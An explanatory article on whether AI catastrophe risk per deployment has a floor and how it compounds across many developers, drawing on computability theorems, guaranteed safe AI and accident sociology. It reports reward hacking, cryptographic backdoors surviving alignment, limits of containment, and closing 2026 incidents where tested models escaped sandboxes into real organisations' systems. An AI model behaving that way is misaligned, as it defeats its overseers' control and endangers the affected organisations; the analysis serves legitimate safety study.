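# Irreducible risk per AI deployment and how it compounds across many developers

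## The argument in outline and the quantities it uses

Irreducible risk per deployment is the chance of catastrophe that would remain each time someone built and used an advanced AI model, even if the builder did everything right. The term is part of an argument about the companies that make the most capable AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Proponents accept that some of these companies may be careful and skilled, but they hold that care and skill cannot eliminate the risk from any one model, and that small risks accumulate as many companies keep building new models. If each deployment independently carried a 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 deployments would be 63%.

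Each developer has a 0.99 chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the chance that all 100 avoid one is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding the percentages would give 100%, which overstates the danger because, although the average number of catastrophes is one, some possible histories would contain two or three and others none.

The argument has four premises. In each, a "run" means the training of one model together with its later use.

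1. Every run carries some risk that competence cannot remove. The lowest risk that any level of competence can reach, for a model of a given capability, is the *risk floor*, and the premise is that this floor lies above zero.
2. Many developers repeat the runs. The number of risky steps they take between them is the *exposure*.
3. The developers' failures are at least partly independent. If a single shared fact, such as a flaw in a training method that everyone uses, settled whether all the models were safe, then 100 runs would amount to one roll of the dice. Such a shared fact is a *common cause*.
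4. One failure can be decisive, and nothing ends the exposure first. A *decisive failure* is one from which the world cannot recover, whatever other developers do. The exposure might end early if governments stopped the runs, say, or if one safe and powerful system made later failures harmless.

The conclusion is that keeping the total risk low requires either an extremely small risk per run or few runs. At 1% per run, the total passes 10% on the eleventh run. Keeping the total to 1% over 100 runs would require a risk of no more than about 0.01% per run.

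In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, objects to one version of this picture, recalling people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks the choices of developers and governments change the odds, and that the right choices can make the risks very small, though not "precisely zero". The four premises do not require fixed odds. Even if a developer's choices cut the risk a hundredfold, the argument would still hold as long as some risk remained and the runs went on for long enough. But a hundredfold cut would allow roughly a hundred times as many runs for the same total risk, so it matters a great deal how small "very small" is.

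### Training, deployment and developers

Developers start making a large AI model with pre-training. They feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then post-train the model, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes post-training as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. In this argument,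 a *training run* is the whole process, including both pre-training and post-training.

Deployment means putting a model to use. In a public (or external) deployment, customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, or download its weights. In an internal deployment, the company that developed the model uses it itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, treats it as a key source of risk as well as benefit, partly because companies can use their best models for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that how a company uses its most capable system today shapes the systems it will sell later, and that outsiders cannot observe this use. Exposure to risk therefore starts before public release and includes models that are never released.

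The law does not always use "deployment" this way. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 statute on advanced AI, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risk from it and to send the state a summary of any such assessment, by default every three months. Counting only deployments as SB 53 defines them would therefore give too low a number for the argument. The argument needs the *per-deployment risk*, which is the probability that one training run, together with all use of the resulting model inside and outside the company, causes a catastrophe.

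A *frontier developer* is an organisation able to train models at or near the highest capability of the day. California's SB 53 applies the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, defines the term by capability alone and sets no threshold of computing power. A threshold is easier for officials to apply, but it misses developers who reach the same capability with less computation, and the dangers at issue come from what a model can do. The Californian legislature seems to have expected this problem, since it ordered a yearly review of the definitions from 2027.

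### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes, up to human extinction. SB 53 sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The World Internet Conference groups catastrophic and existential risks together as major consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and a possible threat to humanity's long-term survival and development.

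Loss of control is a route to harm rather than an amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Such scenarios could end in extinction or in a condition that people survive but cannot undo. Catastrophes can also happen without loss of control, for example when a terrorist gets help from a model that follows instructions.

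These distinctions matter because the word has to keep one meaning through all four premises. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law, but it would not be a decisive failure, because the world's developers would still be at work afterwards. If someone estimates a 1% risk of an event on that scale, the risk of extinction is presumably much lower, and using the 1% figure for extinction would make the argument look far stronger than it is.

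### How many developers, and how many models

The strictest counts give about five frontier developers at the end of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the leading ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House safety accord in September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names a similar group as the signatories, consisting of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies, including Microsoft, fall under SB 53.

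Including Chinese developers makes the number much larger. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, covers ten major ones in its tally *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Whether all ten count as near the frontier depends on how strictly "near" is defined. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Five is therefore a fair count of the developers at the very front, and fifteen is a generous count that includes those near it.

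According to the same Chinese tally, Anthropic released eight flagship models between 1 January and 22 September 2026, OpenAI released six, and the ten Chinese developers released at least 28. That makes at least 42 in 265 days, or about one every six days, not counting Google, Meta and xAI. In the first week of September, Anthropic released new models on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

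The number of releases is only a rough estimate of the number of runs. Developers often fine-tune an existing model further without repeating the pre-training, so several releases may come from one big run. But companies also keep some models internal, and a count of releases misses those. If each release counts as one run, those twelve companies would take about 21 months to complete the 100 runs in the opening example.

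### Units of risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes risk as the probability of an unwanted event, such as a 5% chance that a language model answers a query wrongly, from risk as expected loss, which is probability times consequence. In its example of expected loss, a 1% chance of bad medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000 give $5,000 per consultation. The compounding argument is about probabilities. Expected loss cannot give the chance that the world gets through unharmed, because it can be the same for frequent small accidents and for one rare disaster.

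A probability also needs a unit, because "a 1% risk" could mean 1% per query, per model, per month of a company's operation or over the company's lifetime. The table shows the chance that a single developer causes at least one catastrophe within a year if it releases eleven flagship models a year, which is Anthropic's pace in 2026. The calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally risky.

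| A 1% risk per... | What the unit takes in | Chance of catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One input to a model and the response to it | Practically certain |
| Model | One training run and all use of the result | About 10% |
| Company-month | Everything the developer does in a month | About 11% |
| Company lifetime of ten years | Everything the developer ever does | About 0.1% |

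The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses the risk per query as the probability of C(M(x)) for an input x drawn from a distribution D. M(x) is what the model does in response, C is a detector that flags any action leading to large-scale harm, and D describes the inputs the model will meet. This probability has to be very small because models answer so many queries. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. If a model handles 20 trillion tokens a day, at an assumed 1,000 tokens per query, it answers 20 billion queries a day and a trillion in 50 days. To keep the model's total risk over those 50 days to 1%, the risk per query would have to be about one in a hundred trillion. A risk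 of one in a billion per query would mean about twenty catastrophes on the first day.

Risk per model and risk per company-month look interchangeable in the table only because eleven models a year is close to one a month. They diverge when the pace of releases changes. By the count in 新智元, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, or about five a year and then about twenty. At a steady 1% per model, the yearly risk from the two companies would have risen from 5% to 18%. At a steady 1% per company-month, it would have been 21% in both years. Time is the better unit for dangers that don't depend on a launch, such as the theft of a model's weights. The lifetime figure is the easiest to misread, because 1% per company-month looks small but compounds to 70% for one company over ten years.

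The choice of unit also assumes something about where the danger arises. If each query could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk grows with use. If training settles whether a model is dangerous, another trillion queries add little risk, and the per-model figure is the natural one. In some intermediate cases, the *hazard* (the chance of catastrophe at the next step, given that none has happened so far) starts high when a model first goes into use and then falls. Extrapolating the first month's risk over ten years would then overstate the total, perhaps enormously.

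## What "irreducible" means, and whether mathematics sets a floor

Suppose a developer has perfect skill and as much time and money as it wants. Let *d* be any possible way of building and using a model of capability *c*, including how to train it, how long to test it and who may use it. Let *r(d)* be the probability of catastrophe per deployment under *d*, given everything the developer could find out. The risk floor *F(c)* is the greatest lower bound of *r(d)* over all possible *d*.

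The floor on risk, meaning its greatest lower bound, can be zero even if no method reaches zero. Suppose every extra year of safety work halved the risk from a model. Every model would still carry some risk, but the floor would be zero, because a developer could make the risk as low as it liked by working longer. The compounding argument works only if the floor is above zero and high enough to matter over many runs.

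Risk that a developer could remove if it had a thousand years and no rivals is not part of the floor, even if removing it looks hopeless to a company with a launch next month. The definition also fixes the capability of the model. Otherwise a developer could reach zero risk by building nothing, so every floor would be zero and the premise would be false for a trivial reason. Each level of capability therefore has its own floor. The floor is presumably close to zero for a spell-checker, and nobody knows what it is for a system that could run a laboratory. A developer that builds a weaker model than it could has moved to a different floor, and one that builds nothing has reduced the exposure. Either choice may be wise, but neither shows that anyone can build a frontier model safely.

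### Risks that look like a floor

A risk can be above zero and still be too small to matter. If the floor were one in a trillion per run, the argument would still be valid, but a hundred runs would carry a total risk of about one in ten billion, which nobody would need to act on.

The risk left by today's methods may also look permanent when it isn't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate more than sixtyfold, to under 0.4% per decade. An engineer in 1875 could have called the collapses irreducible, but that would have been true only of the methods available at the time.

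Competition can keep a risk in place even when developers know how to remove it. If the safety work takes two years and a rival will launch in two months, a company may skip the work. Unlike a true floor, the resulting risk could be removed by a treaty, but without one it accumulates over many runs just as a floor would. Accidents inside well-run organisations may also keep the actual risk above the floor, since the floor assumes perfect skill, which no company has.

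Separating chance from ignorance is harder. Suppose an expert puts a model's risk at 10%. This could mean that the model has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of use, in which case the risk over twenty years is 88%. It could also mean that there is a 10% chance the model has a fatal flaw, which would cause a catastrophe in the first year. In that case the risk over twenty years is still 10%, and running a second copy adds no risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts' probabilities are often best guesses. Many of the percentages in this debate therefore partly express ignorance.

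Ignorance can compound too. If twenty different models each had a separate 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one contained it would again be 88%. Compounding depends on whether the unknown facts are independent, not on whether they are called "chance" or "ignorance". Machine-learning researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty for roughly this distinction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) finds the existing discussions incoherent because two categories are too few for all the quantities people want to describe.

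If a developer with unlimited time could discover the flaw and fix it, the 10% is not part of the floor. But ignorance would work as a floor if nobody could ever find out whether the model is flawed, even though the model's safety was settled on the day training ended. The mathematical arguments are meant to show that some ignorance is permanent.

### The dispute over "very small" risks

Amodei argues that the risks can be very small because each danger depends on something a developer controls. The risk that someone misuses a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how the developer tests them. The risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes safe AI is possible and writes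 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably also require international coordination. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more intelligent than people. The measures Amodei proposes are small by comparison. One is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The project forecasts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

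This is mostly a dispute about time and competition. Lifland wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which makes sense only if the risk can eventually be made low enough. Lifland and Amodei could agree that the floor is close to zero and still disagree about how long it takes to get there and whether any company will have that long.

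The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race while trying to raise its standards. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The complaint seems fair. Amodei's examples show that *r(d)* is higher for a careless developer than for a careful one, but they don't show how low it gets for the most careful developer possible. That gap doesn't prove there is a floor, though. The claim that a floor exists needs its own argument, and the most ambitious attempts come from the theory of computation.

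### What the theorems prove

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A problem that no procedure can solve in every case is *undecidable*. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting.

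*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), could always correctly determine whether a program R with input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I and then carries out a harmful act. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

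Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. They also define containment strictly, as a strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Their proof does not rule out a more cautious strategy that sometimes stops a harmless machine. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are, for practical purposes, confident that none will start a nuclear war, but they don't think it obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Still, the mathematical limit they identify is on using one AI to guarantee that another poses *no* catastrophic risk, and a risk above zero may still be negligible. The use of Rice's theorem here is also disputed. In *On Formally Undecidable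 Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) develops a different formalism and finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible.

A more recent result applies to the kind of neural networks that companies actually build. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that examine an AI system and declare it aligned or unaligned. Ideally such a procedure would have three properties:

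- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it never rejects an aligned one.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

Agarwal proves that no procedure can have all three if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. One reason is that verification is computationally hard. For Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation, it is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. But verifying them is still NP-hard, which means that no fast method works in every case, on the standard assumption that P and NP differ.

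The other reason is statistical. Agarwal illustrates it with a toy classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input in that gap cannot tell them apart. With *n* test inputs, some gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide always remains.

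The example also shows a limit of the proof, which assumes that the tester learns about the system only from its outputs. Anyone who could read the threshold from the classifier's parameters would know the answer. Nobody can read a large network that easily, but researchers who study the inner workings of models are trying to do something similar. Agarwal lists combining this research with formal verification as an open problem.

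Agarwal also shows that any two of the three properties can be achieved together. Giving up completeness is the most useful option for a cautious developer, because the remaining procedure is fast and never passes a bad system, though it rejects some good ones. In one experiment, Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then checked it with a sound method called interval bound propagation. The method certified the network on up to 49% of the region and returned "inconclusive" from 64% upwards. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so some of the inconclusive results may reflect real errors in the network instead of limits of the method.

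In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping claim. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable in principle for a single fixed, finite system, although the computation may be hopelessly long, but argues that no guarantee can cover all finite systems at once, or a system that can rewrite itself. In the second case, no algorithm can determine from a system's certified safety today whether it will be safe after its next modification. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, on this account, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and would need its own supervisor.

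Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a narrow AI can have a lasting certificate. But this conclusion depends largely on the definition of "narrow", which covers any system that has stopped changing what it does. A frontier model whose weights stay fixed after training would seem to count as narrow however capable it is, and its developer could check each new version separately. Models that write their own tools or train their successors come closer to the self-modifying case. But engineers could require even these models to prove that each change is safe before making it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such approach, proof-carrying code, and treats it as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

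Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on this literature to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. In one of the cited results, researchers constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann concedes that the cited results are worst-case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify, but argues that they still matter because a general guarantee must hold in the worst case too.

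Großmann adds that near-perfect alignment may not be enough, because rare failures accumulate with use and a single failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves. Großmann assumes a failure rate above zero but does not show that it has to stay there, and most failures are not catastrophes.

### From "no general test" to "every system carries risk"

The theorems about general procedures show that for any test, there is some system that the test gets wrong or cannot settle. This does not imply the premise about the risk floor, which is that *every* system of a given capability carries risk.

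The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), soon after Alfonseca's work appeared in a journal. CSER notes that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can often prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with proof in mind. They could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines, which would make the key assumption of Alfonseca and colleagues false. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

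*Design implement and verify*, an online essay, objects that the argument from Rice's theorem proves too much. By the same reasoning, "adds two numbers" is undecidable, meaning that no test can determine for every program whether it adds two numbers, yet nobody distrusts calculators for that reason.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. The "busy beaver" problem asks which Turing machine with a given number of states writes the most symbols before it halts. No general method can solve it, and Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines had resisted every attempt to determine whether they halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

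The theorems also fall short of the premise because a system that nobody can certify may still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita makes this point about Gödel's incompleteness theorem, noting that some systems are safe even though a given formal framework cannot prove it. Such a system never causes a catastrophe. Without a proof, people are less confident than they could have been, but how much less depends on their other evidence, and none of these theorems gives a value for *F(c)*.

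*The Alignment Trap* (2025) comes closer to a claim about risk. It describes how to construct a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a cryptographic backdoor. No efficient alignment method that preserves the policy's abilities can discover the secret key, so the backdoor survives every such method. This strong result applies to one contrived system. It is a good reason to fear a saboteur who can tamper with a model, but it does not show that an honest developer's model contains such a backdoor.

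The work closest to the premise concerns ordinary learning, without any malicious construction. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, finds that *reward hacking* is "globally inevitable" when the range of tasks is large and samples are finite. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. In this analysis, it happens because training under-covers the rare situations in which mistakes are most serious. But reward hacking somewhere in an enormous space of tasks is very far from a catastrophe, and Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter for safety instead of covering everything evenly. Nayebi also constructs algorithms that achieve alignment under idealised conditions.

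The theorems still rule out a universal scanner that regulators could run on any company's model and always get the right verdict. A developer that wants a proof of safety has to restrict itself to designs it can check, which could make its models less capable. Alfonseca and colleagues think the loss of capability would be prohibitive, because work on epidemics, poverty or climate change needs programs too general for formal verification. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so a system that solves them need not be able to run arbitrary programs. No theorem establishes which view is right. If no checkable design could match a frontier model, the floor on risk for frontier models might be positive, but showing that would still take a separate argument.

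### Guaranteed safe AI

*Guaranteed safe AI*, a programme set out by Dalrymple and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to build AI that people can check. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. In one of their examples, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification rules out any sequence that could help make a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a set bound.

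This approach avoids much of the difficulty in the theorems because verification doesn't require understanding the AI. The verifier can check each output before it affects anything and reject whatever it can't verify. A proof is usually far easier to check than to find, so a powerful and opaque system could search for proofs while a few hundred lines of human-written code checked them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the space of possible situations remains unexamined.

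Critics reply that the proof is only as good as the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the original problem remains and "you've just moved it around a bit", since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail.

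Defenders accept that the model will be imperfect. A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that the model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a more cautious system when they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This argument works well for an AI that deliberately plans a takeover, but it is weaker for accidents and misuse, which can end in disaster without anyone having modelled the world accurately.

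Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model compound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI acts for *n* steps, then a proof of safety relative to the model gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n* that the AI is safe in reality. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million and about 37% if ε is one in ten thousand. So even a flawless proof can leave a risk that grows with the number of steps, and whether that risk has a floor depends on how small ε can get.

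Großmann thinks a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment, and gives an example in which the missing fact is about the future. An AI helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes useful to an attacker. Großmann also cites a game-theoretic result that if an AI cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones.

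These seem better candidates for a positive floor than anything in the theory of computation, because more skill or more time before launch would not obviously remove them. The developer with a thousand years couldn't study a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. But it could watch for new pathogens after launch and restrict the model when one appeared, so the floor would depend on how quickly the developer could react.

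## Whether competent organisations still have accidents

An organisation can react quickly to a danger only if somebody notices it, tells the people who can act on it, and persuades them that it is real. Since the 1980s, sociologists have disagreed about whether any organisation can do this reliably enough to run dangerous technology without disasters. One school holds that accidents are unavoidable in a certain kind of system, however able the people in charge. If AI development is such a system, it may have a risk floor for reasons unrelated to the theory of computation. The rival school studies organisations that have run dangerous systems for years with almost no serious accidents.

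### Normal accident theory

Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which classifies systems by two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. For example, two machines might share a power supply, so that a fault in one causes odd behaviour in the other. A system has *tight coupling* when trouble spreads faster than people can intervene, because the steps run in a fixed order with no slack between them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since fixing a mistake in one department can usually wait until next week, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow judged nuclear power stations, chemical plants and aircraft to be both complex and tightly coupled.

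In any large system, small faults happen all the time. If the system is complex, some of them will eventually combine in a way that no designer thought of. If it is also tightly coupled, the combination does its damage before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow added that a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs drilled obedience to central orders, and he thought no organisation could provide both.

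Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance workers had left two valves shut. A paper tag hid one of the lights that would have revealed this. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down as intended. The relief valve then stuck open. A control room lamp wrongly indicated that it had closed, because the lamp showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

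Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile a gauge showed a high water level, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, but not for this combination.

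Perrow also argued that extra safeguards can make matters worse. Each one adds parts that can fail and connections that nobody has thought through, and it may tempt managers to run the system harder. The valve that drained the reactor at Three Mile Island was a safety device. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates late in the project, on the advice of a safety committee. In 1966 one of the plates broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

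Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that accidents can happen while every component works to specification, so a model that passes all its tests may still be part of an unsafe system. They say people can reduce the risk but never "solve" it, which is compatible with a risk floor of zero. They also write that the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal were well known beforehand, and that people failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. If so, better organisations could have avoided those disasters.

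The same may be true of Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), used such evidence to argue that poor management explains the accident better than complexity does.

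### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Crews launch and land jets about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are new to the job. Several people watch every landing, and anyone who sees a hazard may stop operations, whatever their rank.

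The Berkeley group found that orders on the deck come down the ranks in quiet periods, but when the pace picks up, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision and senior officers go along with it. Similarly, when traffic builds up in an air traffic controller's sector, colleagues come over to watch the screen with them, and supervisors help instead of giving orders. The group's answer to Perrow's dilemma is that an organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others.

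Roberts suggested identifying such organisations by asking how often they could have failed catastrophically and didn't. If the answer is tens of thousands of times, the organisation is highly reliable. An AI risk of one in 20,000 per run would be low enough, since it would add up to about 0.5% over 100 runs. But a carrier's crew builds its record by repeating much the same operation thousands of times a year, while AI developers train only a few frontier models a year, each meant to do things the last one couldn't. The Berkeley group also chose its cases because they had gone well, so we can't learn from them how many organisations with the same habits failed.

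Scott Sagan tested both schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls in the archives, although no American weapon had ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield, a record that seemed to favour the optimists. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the wrong alarm to ring, and pilots began to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

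In another of Sagan's cases, a safeguard created a new danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications failed, the crew could confirm whether the base still existed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the base and the bomber together, which would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

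Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. One reason was that officers hid close calls or described them as successes to protect their careers and budgets, so the organisation learned less than it should have. Defenders of the high-reliability school can reply that the officer at Volk Field did stop the planes, and that backups exist to catch errors. La Porte objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents.

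### Why neither school gives a rate

Once La Porte's objection is granted, the two schools largely agree that accidents can happen. They disagree about how often, and neither gives a number. By "normal", Perrow meant that accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. He compared them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. The claim that accidents will happen is equally compatible with a risk of one in ten per run and one in ten million.

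Some complex and tightly coupled industries have greatly reduced their accident rates. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety* (2024), estimated that a passenger's risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold improvement in a technology that Perrow placed among the dangerous ones. If AI developers started with a 1% risk per run and achieved the same improvement, the total risk over 100 runs would fall from 63% to about 2.5%. The airline death rate was still falling at the end of the period, with no sign of a floor.

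The comparison with aviation is too favourable to AI in one respect. Airlines and regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and the industry was able to carry on after each one. AI developers cannot learn from a catastrophe that ends everything, so they have to learn from smaller accidents, several of which happened in 2026.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from at least four developers broke into real organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. Developers run these tests to find out what a model could do if misused. To measure its full ability, they switch off some of its usual safeguards and rely instead on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment from which the model should not be able to reach real systems.

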